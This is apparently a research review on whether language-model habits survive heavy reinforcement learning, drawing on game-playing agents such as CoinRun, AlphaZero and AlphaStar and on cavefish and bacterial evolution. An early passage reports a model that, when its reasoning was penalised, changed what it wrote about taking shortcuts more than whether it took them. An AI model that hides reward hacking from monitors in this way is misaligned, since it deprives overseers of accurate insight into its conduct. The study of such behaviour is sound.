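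*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads, small components that move information between words, that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used to answer chemistry questions. After training on science questions, the RL version still used 72.5% of these heads and the SFT version 59.0%. But chemistry was part of the training task, so this is weak evidence about mechanisms that training never exercised. The RL version's outputs had also moved further from the original model's than the SFT version's had. That doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, which concerns movement on the new task, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured movement on other tasks.

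### Suppression and removal

Google reported in October 2026 that accidentally penalising a model's written reasoning changed what the model wrote about taking shortcuts more than whether it took them. An ability that a model no longer shows after fine-tuning may likewise still be in its weights.

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* describes several tests of this. The researchers trained Qwen and other models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to everyday questions. The trained models mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and instruction following, but some became much worse at difficult mathematics. Training Qwen on answers from stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, also made it worse, so imitating a weaker model can't fully explain the loss.

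A little training on each model's own earlier answers usually restored most of its performance, even though those answers came from ordinary chat. Starting a solution with some of the original model's text also helped. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the Llama-style examples as one mode and examples in the model's own style as another. The model then did badly at mathematics only in the Llama mode. It evidently still had the ability but couldn't use it well in an unfamiliar style.

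Qwen tends to use mathematical formatting and headings even in ordinary chat. After training on Llama's answers, it stopped formatting its reasoning this way and reasoned worse, perhaps because its earlier RL had trained it to reason only in that style. A trait that might seem like a harmless quirk, and that any new model could do without, may therefore still be useful to a model that learned its skills alongside it.

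The experiments on step size support the same conclusion. Large steps that removed an untrained behaviour often damaged mathematical ability too, but about 40 correct solutions to olympiad problems restored most of it. Forty examples couldn't teach olympiad mathematics from scratch, so the large steps must have suppressed the ability and left most of it intact.

Some of the damage was deeper. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, Qwen recovered fully, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not. In a separate test, a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers still fell short of the original model when allowed up to 64 attempts at each problem, though the gap narrowed. RL on olympiad problems didn't reliably restore performance either, even though it rewarded what the models had lost.

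Quick recovery is also weaker evidence when the trait is a simple habit than when it is a difficult skill. Forty examples could probably teach almost any model to mention goblins, even one that had never done so. Fast relearning of the folklore habit would therefore mean little without a comparison, like Kaleem's, to a model that never had the habit.

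## Habits of game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers rarely know how much a language model's habit reduces its reward. This is easier to study in games, where the score is exact and a program can play millions of rounds. In game-playing agents, reinforcement learning has removed some habits that led to losses, but it has preserved habits that always coincided with reward during training. Where two choices were about equally good, separate training runs often settled on different ones. The classic studies date from 2017 to 2022. Newer work supports most of their conclusions but revises the one that learning real-time strategy requires examples of human play.

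### Running past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

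An agent that ignores the coin will still often hit it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with 100,000 training levels, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tried an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training, had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates.

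More training on the same levels would not correct this, because running right earns full reward on all of them. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent go to the coin wherever it was.

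The 2% result is striking because the habit loses so little reward on such a mixture. If an agent that runs right misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, it loses at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the total reward. The goblin comments that earned 0.99 in the toy model had a similar disadvantage. However, the CoinRun agents trained on the mixed levels from the start, so the experiment shows that a few varied levels can prevent a habit but doesn't show that they would remove an existing one.

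Imperfect habits can also persist. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go there. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around that corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent occasionally tried to reach the collected keys shown in the corner of the screen.

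*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how such habits can survive. If the reward on each level is between 0 and 1, a habit that conflicts with the intended goal on a fraction α of training levels lowers the average reward by at most α. When training only gets within ε of the best possible average, an agent with the wrong goal can count as fully trained if α is no larger than ε.

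Heavier training should reduce ε, so it could eliminate a habit that costs reward on even a few levels, but not when α is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. They prove that an agent within ε of the optimum for this kind of training is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. For a goblin habit that breaks one repair in ten thousand, finding more of those repairs to train on could therefore work better than a much longer run on the usual ones.

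### Openings that AlphaGo Zero found and dropped

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It began with random moves but rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use. The sequences it favoured changed over three days of training and 4.9 million games.

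| Training time | AlphaGo Zero's play |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Captures stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 10 hours | Favours a weak corner move |
| 19 hours | Shows the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive |
| 36 hours | Outperforms AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol |
| 47 hours | Favours the "3-3 invasion", a corner sequence common among professionals, but later switches to a new variation |
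| 72 hours | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |

The weak corner move presumably lost games, which would explain why training removed it. The decline of the 3-3 invasion is harder to interpret, because the frequency of each sequence doesn't show whether the new variation was stronger or only equally good.

A sequence's value can also change during self-play, because the opponent improves too. A corner move that wins against a beginner may lose once the opponent learns the right reply, so a habit can go from useful to harmful even though the rules stay the same. A fixed set of maths problems does not adapt to the model.

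### Separate runs with different favourites

AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by the same method. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tracked its preferences through training and found that it dropped some moves soon after finding them. For example, after both sides had advanced their king's pawn two squares, it briefly favoured advancing White's queen's pawn too, then switched to a knight move.

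McGrath and colleagues also compared four training runs that differed only in their random seeds. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black usually replies either with a knight move called the Berlin Defence or by advancing the a-pawn one square. The team, which includes the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, sees no major theoretical difference between the two replies. The table shows the probability each network assigned to each reply after a million training steps.

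| Run | Berlin Defence | Advance of the a-pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

The runs were similar in other ways. McGrath and colleagues tested a second run for human chess concepts, such as threats to the queen, and found that these had developed in much the same way as in the first. The runs therefore seem to have been alike in what matters for winning and to have differed where the choice mattered little.

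This looks like the toy model's result that the likelier of two equally rewarded actions takes over, but AlphaZero learns differently. It searches ahead from each position and trains its network to match how often the search tried each move. The search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + cP/(1 + N),

where Q is the move's estimated value, P is the network's current probability for it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is approximately the same for every move in the position. If two moves have exactly equal Q, the search keeps P/(1 + N) about equal for both. It then tries them roughly in proportion to their current probabilities, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

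A small difference in the estimated values (Q) of two moves, even a mistaken one, breaks the tie between them. The search tries the higher-rated move more often, and the network learns to favour it. The network then trains more on the positions that follow, which could make that move actually better for that run. In this way, small accidents early in training could produce preferences of around 90%.

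Training reduced the variety in White's first move but did not eliminate it. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures this variety, where p is the probability of each move. It fell from 4.32 bits, an even spread over all 20 legal moves, to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs, equivalent to seven or eight equally likely moves. Some of the remaining variety reflects random noise that the developers add to the training games.

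Recent experiments have found similar differences between runs. *PopGen* (2026) describes a game called Point-Mass Rendezvous, in which agents trained by self-play each settled on one of four landmarks. Groups of four separately trained agents settled on an average of 2.8 different landmarks, close to the 2.7 expected if each agent had picked one at random (4 × (1 − 0.75⁴)).

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans* (2026) compares five self-play runs of a cooperative game in which players give each other hints. The common conventions were very similar across runs, and the large differences were all in categories that made up less than 1% of plays. Rare habits may vary more because they come up less often in training, or because they affect the score less.

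Not all self-play agents develop incompatible habits. In the simulated traffic of *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from different training runs drove together about as successfully as copies of the same agent. Driving may leave less room for arbitrary conventions. The agents could still have had different driving styles that didn't interfere with each other.

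Self-play can also make the individuals within a population more alike. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) reports that evolved chess agents lost their individual differences within 7 to 13 generations when they played against opponents built on the same model. It suggests that AlphaZero-style training may suppress variety too. But these agents were trained by evolution rather than RL, and AlphaZero's four runs show that separate programs can each become more uniform and still differ from one another.

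### What AlphaStar kept from human players

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained more like a language model because it learned to imitate people before it began RL. According to DeepMind (2019), an early version learned the basic tactics and strategies of online players by imitation alone, and this was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games.

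In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained the later version of AlphaStar to imitate play from 971,000 recorded human games. RL then started from this imitating network, and a KL penalty discouraged the agent from diverging from it. The agent sometimes earned extra reward for following a human player's build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. Training also periodically reset some of the agent's opponents to the original imitating network, which kept reintroducing human play.

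To see how much the human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified versions on one map and rated their playing strength.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent. Starting reinforcement learning from human play, with no penalty for departing from it, added only 84 points to imitation alone. Including the penalty added another 380. If the human habits had been useless, holding the agent close to them should not have helped this much.

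Vinyals and colleagues give an example of how RL can discard a useful trait. An agent may fight well with ground units but not yet know how to use aircraft. Building aircraft makes it lose more often at first, so it learns to build fewer of them, even though skilled use of aircraft might win more games. A trait can therefore disappear because the agent is currently bad at using it. The KL penalty gives the agent time to improve.

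There is less evidence about which particular habits survived. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map and target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person could. Vinyals and colleagues say it didn't seem to exploit these abilities, which they attribute to its training on human data. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, agreed that its control was precise but didn't feel superhuman. Neither observation comes from comparing agents trained with and without human data. The mix of units that AlphaStar built also changed throughout RL, so it did not simply preserve the strategies it had copied.

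Human data can also make a program play worse. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but it was also trained on human games and used hand-designed inputs. It lost 89 games to 11 against a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. The human games may have left Master with bad habits that RL failed to remove, but the hand-designed inputs or the amount of training could also explain the result.

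Agents can also learn real-time strategy games without human examples. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent from random weights, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent for the same game, which began by imitating experts, reached only the top 25.

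The new agent still needed help at the start, because a random player almost never captures the opponent's base. Straka and colleagues first placed the two bases close together and gradually moved them apart. This gave the agent early wins to learn from, which is part of what human games did for AlphaStar. But Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, so their result doesn't show that AlphaStar could have managed without human data.

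### Preferences that change while the score stays flat

A habit might also come and go without settling. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found such instability in agents playing Atari games, in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. These agents estimate the value of each available action and usually take the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. *Policy churn* is rapid change in the greedy actions during training.

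The agents already keep an older copy of their network to stabilise learning. Schaul and colleagues compared it with the current network at moments when it was exactly one update behind, using situations from the agent's stored experience. For two policies π and π′, the change in situation s is

W = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|,

summed over the actions a. When both policies always take their greedy action, W is 1 if that action has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The average of W is therefore the fraction of situations in which the preferred action switched.

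In a typical training run, a single update changed the agent's greedy action, the one it rated highest, in about 10% of situations. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 researchers how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000. At that rate of change per update, the greedy action in an average situation would change about a million times over ten million updates. Late in training, when the score had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of the greedy actions.

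The score can stay flat partly because many choices don't matter. A character in mid-fall may move the same way whatever the player presses, and going up and then left can lead to the same place as going left and then up. But most switches were between actions that don't always have the same effect, and adding redundant actions barely changed the amount of churn.

Churn persisted when the researchers kept the training data constant but fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. They conclude that it comes from noisy updates to a network whose weights affect many situations at once. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same unexpected changes in a network's outputs for situations outside the current training batch, and argues that changes in value estimates and in preferred actions reinforce each other.

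Churn can be useful because it makes an agent try different actions. Many agents learned well without any deliberately added randomness, but when Schaul and colleagues removed that randomness and also reduced churn, performance collapsed in most games.

If a neutral habit behaved like this, whether the final agent had it would depend partly on when training stopped. A developer could check by testing several versions saved close together. Averaging the weights over training may also help. Straka and colleagues found that the averaged agent consistently played better than the latest version, and they think this is partly because averaging smooths out abrupt changes.

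Language models probably churn less than Atari agents. An Atari agent switches actions completely when its estimate for one action rises slightly above its estimate for another, whereas a language model usually samples from its probabilities. If the probability of a goblin comment falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the model's most likely choice changes, but users see almost no difference. Schaul and colleagues also expect less churn in agents that adjust probabilities directly, although one preliminary result suggests that some of these agents can churn a lot.

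### One score and no ready-made character

Game-playing agents and language models can learn through similar algorithms, and both can keep a habit that always accompanied reward during training. But games leave less room for traits that don't affect reward. Nearly every move in a chess game can affect who wins, while a software-repair model can word a comment in many ways without changing whether its code passes the tests. The strong effect of training on chess moves is therefore only weak evidence about how training affects a language model's vocabulary.

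Most of these agents also started from random weights, so they had not learned about human personalities before they began training on the game. A chess program that comes to favour the Berlin Defence has not learned to associate that preference with a trait such as patience. A language model has already learned which behaviours and traits tend to go together in people, which may be why training one to defect in a simple game also raised its score on a narcissism questionnaire.

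AlphaStar is the closest parallel, but its ablations measured only playing strength. To learn what happened to its human habits, researchers would have to compare versions trained with and without the penalty for departing from human play. They would need to look at details that don't affect winning, such as where the agent looks during quiet moments or which of two equivalent building sites it chooses.

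## What evolution does with traits that no longer help

Evolution gives only limited support to the idea that heavy training removes whatever the task doesn't need. Many animals that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, but biologists still argue about why such traits disappear, and their main explanations depend on conditions that are weak or absent when a company trains a language model.

Natural selection normally maintains a useful trait by removing the mutations that damage it. A river fish with a broken eye gene finds less food and leaves fewer offspring, but in a dark cave the same mutation does no harm. Biologists call this weakening or end of selection on a trait *relaxed selection*. It doesn't remove the trait by itself, but the trait can then disappear in two ways. If the trait uses energy or gets in the way, selection favours animals without it. If it does neither, random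 mutations can still damage it, and selection no longer removes them.

### Why cavefish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra has a river form with eyes and a cave form without them. The two forms can interbreed, so researchers can compare them closely. For *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015), a team led by Damian Moran of Lund University calculated how much oxygen the eyes and the vision-related parts of the brain consume, according to National Geographic's *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution* (2015). Vision accounted for 15% of the energy used at rest in a 1-gram fish, but 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain make up less of a larger body.

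Cavefish save energy by having no daily metabolic rhythm, as well as by having no eyes. River fish use more oxygen during what would be daytime, even in constant darkness, but cavefish don't. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) estimate that lacking this rhythm saves cavefish 27% of their energy.

Saving energy this way matters most if food is scarce, and Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, note that few researchers have checked whether it is. Charles Breder, who spent years observing the fish, doubted that their caves were short of food. The cave form of a South American electric fish has lost its eyes but still generates electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance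 in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers from this that the fish has enough to eat and that its eyes probably decayed without selection against them. That inference isn't certain, because a blind fish that senses its surroundings electrically may need to generate the fields even when food is scarce.

Eyes could also have shrunk as a side effect of selection for another trait. In cavefish embryos, a gene called *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area than in river fish. Experiments that altered its activity changed the eyes, the jaws and the number of taste buds, an example of *pleiotropy*, in which one gene affects several traits. If extra taste buds help a fish in the dark, selection for them could shrink its eyes even if having eyes were no disadvantage. However, Culver and colleagues caution that the natural difference in the gene's activity may be too small to produce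 these effects.

The same doubt applies to a feeding behaviour. Cavefish swim toward vibrating objects, which helps them catch prey in the dark, and the genes behind this behaviour lie in the same two regions of the genome as genes for small eyes. Both traits could come from one gene or from two neighbouring genes. In *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae are independent from eye loss*, Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) found that smaller eyes gave young hybrids no advantage in catching prey in the dark, though they tested the fish only in their first month of life.

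The best evidence for pleiotropy concerns colour. Broken versions of a gene called *oca2* make cavefish albino. When researchers broke the gene in river fish, the fish also slept less. DNA from cavefish in several caves suggests that selection favoured the broken versions, but nobody has yet shown that sleeping less helps a cavefish.

Could mutation have done the job alone? Culver and colleagues give a formula for the chance that broken, harmless versions of a gene have taken over a population after t generations:

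P = 1 − (4Nv + 1)e^(−vt).

Here N is the population size and v is the rate of such mutations per gene per generation. With their figures of N = 200, v = 0.00001 and 10,000 generations, P is about 9%. The review prints 63%, which would require ten times as many generations. A newer estimate puts the split between cave and river fish at 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, which raises P to 80–85%, so there has probably been enough time.

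Immigration is a bigger obstacle, because river fish that enter a cave bring working eye genes. In a model that Culver and colleagues review, unopposed mutation is the main cause of blindness only if the immigration rate is below the mutation rate. For a population of 200, that means less than one arrival every 500 generations. Selection can overcome more immigration, but only if the advantage of blindness is over 48 times the immigration rate. In that population, a 1% advantage would be enough against about one arrival every 24 generations. Since river fish live close by and interbreed with cavefish, this favours the view that losing eyes was an advantage. Most researchers now accept that it was at least somewhat advantageous, according to the biologist Nicolas Rohner in Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes*. Culver and colleagues think both mutation and selection contributed.

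Cavefish have lost their eyes but kept much of the machinery for making them. Their embryos start to build eyes, and the cells die a day or so later. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers gave cavefish embryos the lens of a river fish, and the eye grew a retina and light-sensitive cells. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* reports apparently broken versions of just four vision genes in 47 genomes of these cavefish. By contrast, Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes*, found that the vision genes of a much older group of cavefish had decayed over millions of years. So even the standard example of a lost trait looks more like suppression than removal in its early stages.

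### Small costs and chance

A harmful mutation can spread by luck, and a helpful one can die out with the first animal that carries it. *Fixation* is the point at which one variant has displaced all the others. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability that a single new mutation gets that far:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

N is the number of animals, each with two copies of the gene, and s is the proportional effect of one copy on the number of offspring. As s approaches zero, the formula approaches 1/(2N), so a neutral mutation is as likely as any other copy of the gene to spread to the whole population.

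| Effect of the mutation | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, s = −0.001 | 0.41% | practically zero |
| Neutral, s = 0 | 0.50% | 0.005% |
| Helpful, s = 0.001 | 0.61% | 0.20% |

In the small population, a fitness difference of one part in a thousand barely changes a mutation's odds of spreading to every member. In the large one, the harmful mutation has essentially no chance of doing so, and the helpful one is 40 times as likely to do so as a neutral one. Selection therefore removes small disadvantages only when it is strong relative to chance, with the absolute value of 4Ns well above 1. A mutation that breaks a slightly wasteful organ belongs in the bottom row. In a small cave population, it would spread hardly any faster than a neutral mutation.

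The rate at which neutral mutations accumulate doesn't depend on population size. If each copy of a gene mutates with probability v per generation, a population of N diploid individuals produces 2Nv new mutations per generation. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to the whole population, so the rate of accumulation is 2Nv × 1/(2N) = v. A useless trait that doesn't reduce fitness therefore decays at a pace set by the mutation rate.

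### Twelve populations of bacteria on glucose

Biologists can watch evolution happen in bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. Every day, one hundredth of each population goes into fresh medium and multiplies through about 6.6 generations. The ability to live on other foods no longer seemed useful, so the experiment shows what happens to unused functions under long, strong selection for something else.

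*Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) describes Cooper and Lenski's study of the populations' first 20,000 generations. Three populations developed faulty DNA repair early, which raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. If unused functions decay because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage them, these *mutators* should have lost far more functions than the other populations. If mutations that help the bacteria grow on glucose also damage other functions, the losses should have come early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, and been similar in every population.

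Cooper and Lenski tested the bacteria on plates containing 95 foods and a dye that changes as cells respire, and 64 of the foods gave usable results. After 2,000 generations, the populations as a group had declined on nine of these foods. The number rose to 16 by 10,000 generations and was still 16 at 20,000. The mutator populations had not lost significantly more than the rest. Cooper and Lenski concluded that most of the losses were side effects of adapting to glucose.

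Leiby and Marx (2014) came to the opposite conclusion about the bacteria's diet in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. They repeated the dye test and found a decline even on glucose, where the populations' competitive fitness had risen by about 70%. The dye results explained only 18% of the variation in how fast the bacteria grew, so they measured growth directly, at 20,000 and 50,000 generations. Each case counted below is one strain on one food, compared with the ancestor.

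| Strains | Generation | Grew faster | Grew slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 |
| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

At 20,000 generations, even the mutators had improved on more foods than they had declined on. By 50,000, five of the seven mutator strains grew more slowly on nearly everything except glucose. The others still showed more gains than losses, even though Leiby and Marx chose foods because the dye test had shown losses on them.

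I find the growth measurements much more convincing, and so, apparently, does Cooper.

Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepts that the dye test was an unreliable guide to growth and that the mutators' losses came from mutations that selection did not oppose. He explains that this took so long to show because a normal strain gains only about one mutation per thousand generations. After 50,000 generations, it has about 50 mutations in a genome of over 4,000 genes, so most of its unused functions have not yet been affected.

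Some early losses did involve selection. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper's dissertation traces this to a deletion that happened unusually often, gave a small advantage on glucose, and occurred in cells that also carried mutations with larger benefits. That loss is hard to assign to a single cause.

The most widespread gain was in growth on acetate, which the bacteria themselves release into the flask, so the ability to eat it had never been useless. When Leiby and Marx cooled the cultures from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it completely, probably because the mutations had made the proteins unstable without destroying them.

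### By-products, hitchhikers and reused bones

Some traits never had a use and exist only as by-products of other traits. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared them to spandrels, the tapering spaces left over where arches meet beneath a dome. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin objected to biologists who invent a separate purpose for every feature of an animal. A builder can't remove the spandrels and keep the arches, and selection likewise can't easily remove a by-product without changing whatever produces it.

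A by-product can disappear if it is itself harmful and a separate mutation can reduce it. River tetras adjust their colour to their surroundings by sight. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus hybrids* argues that the first cavefish became darker when they lost their vision, because their bodies kept releasing the hormone that stimulates pigment. The extra pigment wasted energy, which probably contributed to the later loss of colour.

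Hitchhiking is especially thorough in bacteria because they copy their whole genome when they divide, so every mutation in a successful cell spreads with it. Suppose 10% of cells carry a neutral mutation when a very helpful mutation arises in one random cell. There is a 10% chance that this cell carries the neutral mutation, which then rises to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, in which case the neutral mutation falls to zero. The average outcome is still 10%, so hitchhiking makes neutral mutations spread or disappear faster without favouring them overall.

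The hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues measured in RL can be more one-sided. If playful responses tend to mention goblins, the association recurs in every batch of training attempts, and each update can push in the same direction. This kind of hitchhiking is closer to pleiotropy than to a lucky mutation in one bacterium.

Evolution also adapts old structures to new uses. Vertebrate forelimbs, for example, share an arrangement of bones inherited from a common ancestor but serve different purposes in different animals. Marks and colleagues use this as an analogy for their persona selection model. They argue that post-training should likewise adapt characters the model learned in pretraining instead of building an assistant from nothing, because reusing an existing mechanism is simpler.

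This is a good argument that the machinery for simulating characters will survive, but a weaker one that any particular trait will. A whale's flipper still has the bones of a leg, though it can no longer be used for walking. A model could keep using what it learned about people while losing its cheerful sign-offs or its panic when playing Pokémon.

### Equally fit variants under selection and under training

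The replicator equation describes selection in a population so large that chance doesn't matter. If p_i is the share of variant i, r_i is its fitness and r̄ is the average fitness, then

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄).

Dividing by p_i gives the growth rate of ln p_i, and subtracting one variant's growth rate from another's cancels the average:

d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = r₁ − r₂.

The ratio between two equally fit variants therefore stays constant. In the software-repair example, selection would remove the failures and leave the 3-to-2 ratio of goblin comments to plain ones unchanged, while softmax policy-gradient training would keep increasing it.

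Selection in a large population is also better than plain gradient training at removing a common habit that slightly lowers reward. If goblin comments earn 0.99 instead of 1, their ratio to plain comments falls from the start under the replicator equation. In the toy model of RL, that ratio rises for a long time before it falls.

RL with a KL penalty behaves much more like evolution. With fixed fitnesses, the solution of the replicator equation is

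p_i(t) ∝ p_i(0) × e^(r_i t).

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, with t = 1/β. Training to that optimum is equivalent to running selection for a time of 1/β. With β at 0.1, if one response earns 0.01 less than another, its odds relative to the other fall by about 10%, since e^(−0.1) is about 0.905. Training beyond that optimum, with the same penalty and the starting model still as the reference, does not lower those odds further.

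Chance also works differently in evolution and in RL. In a finite population, the ratio of two neutral variants changes at random until one of them is gone. Each variant's chance of taking over equals its current share, so a variant at 20% takes over one time in five. RL without a penalty also favors the more common variant, so a variant at 20% should take over less often than that. A rare useless trait is therefore more likely to vanish in training than in evolution, and a common one is more likely to take over.

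### Where the comparison breaks down

Every generation brings new mutations, and most mutations that affect a working gene make it worse. Training has no equivalent process that keeps corrupting the weights at random. Noisy updates come closest, but they depend on the training data and shrink with the step size. Weight decay is usually too slow to matter. Even in the bacteria, where mutations never stopped, most populations with normal mutation rates kept most of their unused functions for 50,000 generations.

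A language model also needs little extra computation to keep a trait it doesn't use. An eye uses oxygen all day, even when there is nothing to see, but a standard model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not its weights contain a fondness for goblins. The reward includes no penalty for weights either. A habit can lower the reward when it appears in the output, for instance if training penalises long answers. But a habit that never appears during training has no such effect, so removing it brings no saving like the 15% that a small fish gets by going blind.

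Genes that serve many purposes decay slowly, and most weights in a network also serve many purposes. *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared genes in a colourless Chinese cavefish and a related surface fish. It used a ratio that is near 1 when selection does not act on changes to a protein and well below 1 when selection removes most of them. For 17 genes used mainly for pigment, the average was 0.547 in the cavefish and 0.251 in the surface fish. Another 58 genes affect pigment but also do other jobs, and selection for those jobs had protected them. Their averages were 0.246 in the cavefish and 0.186 in the surface fish, which is not a significant difference.

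Skills that share weights with a language model's habits may protect those habits in a similar way. But sharing weights can also make a habit easier to lose, because an update that improves a skill may disturb an unrelated habit. For example, training on English answers stopped Qwen from answering in Spanish. Which effect is stronger probably varies by trait.

A cavefish inherits its ancestors' losses, but a company that pretrains a new model starts again from human text and from text by and about earlier chatbots, so traits that post-training removed can return. This is like river fish moving into the cave, in far greater numbers than one every 24 generations.

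## Whether much heavier training would change the answer

Each new model first learns human characters from its pretraining text, but the amount of reinforcement learning (RL) that follows keeps growing. Researchers disagree about what would happen if RL came to outweigh pretraining. Some expect the Assistant's character to continue, and others expect training to distort or replace it. A third group thinks the outcome depends on which motives a model tries early on, or on which ones earn the most reward. The debate is mostly about goals and values, which matter more for safety than harmless habits do, but the arguments apply to both.

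### Reasons to expect the character to last

Marks and colleagues expect post-training to keep reusing characters because this is the simplest way to produce the behaviour companies want. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate agents with almost any goals and beliefs. Companies then train for behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Adjusting the Assistant should therefore be easier than building a second agent beside it.

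Programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a goal from random weights, so reinforcement learning can clearly create an agent without a human character. Language models differ from those programs in that they already have characters to reuse. This difference matters less the more post-training teaches from scratch, and the evidence on how much it can teach that way is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data, and another in which small models apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect much larger post-training to provide more opportunities for agency that doesn't come from a character.

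A human-like character might also stop being the easiest fit if companies train models for work that no person does, such as interpreting raw genomic data or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But pretraining data now includes text about earlier AI assistants, so future models may have a familiar non-human character to reuse.

Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their model became worse at predicting how assistants behave, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. Sceptics answer that pretraining already matters less, because the exact wording of a question affects answer quality much less than it once did. This change is weak evidence against a continuing character, since a competent person also gives similar answers to differently worded questions.

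### What might lie behind the character

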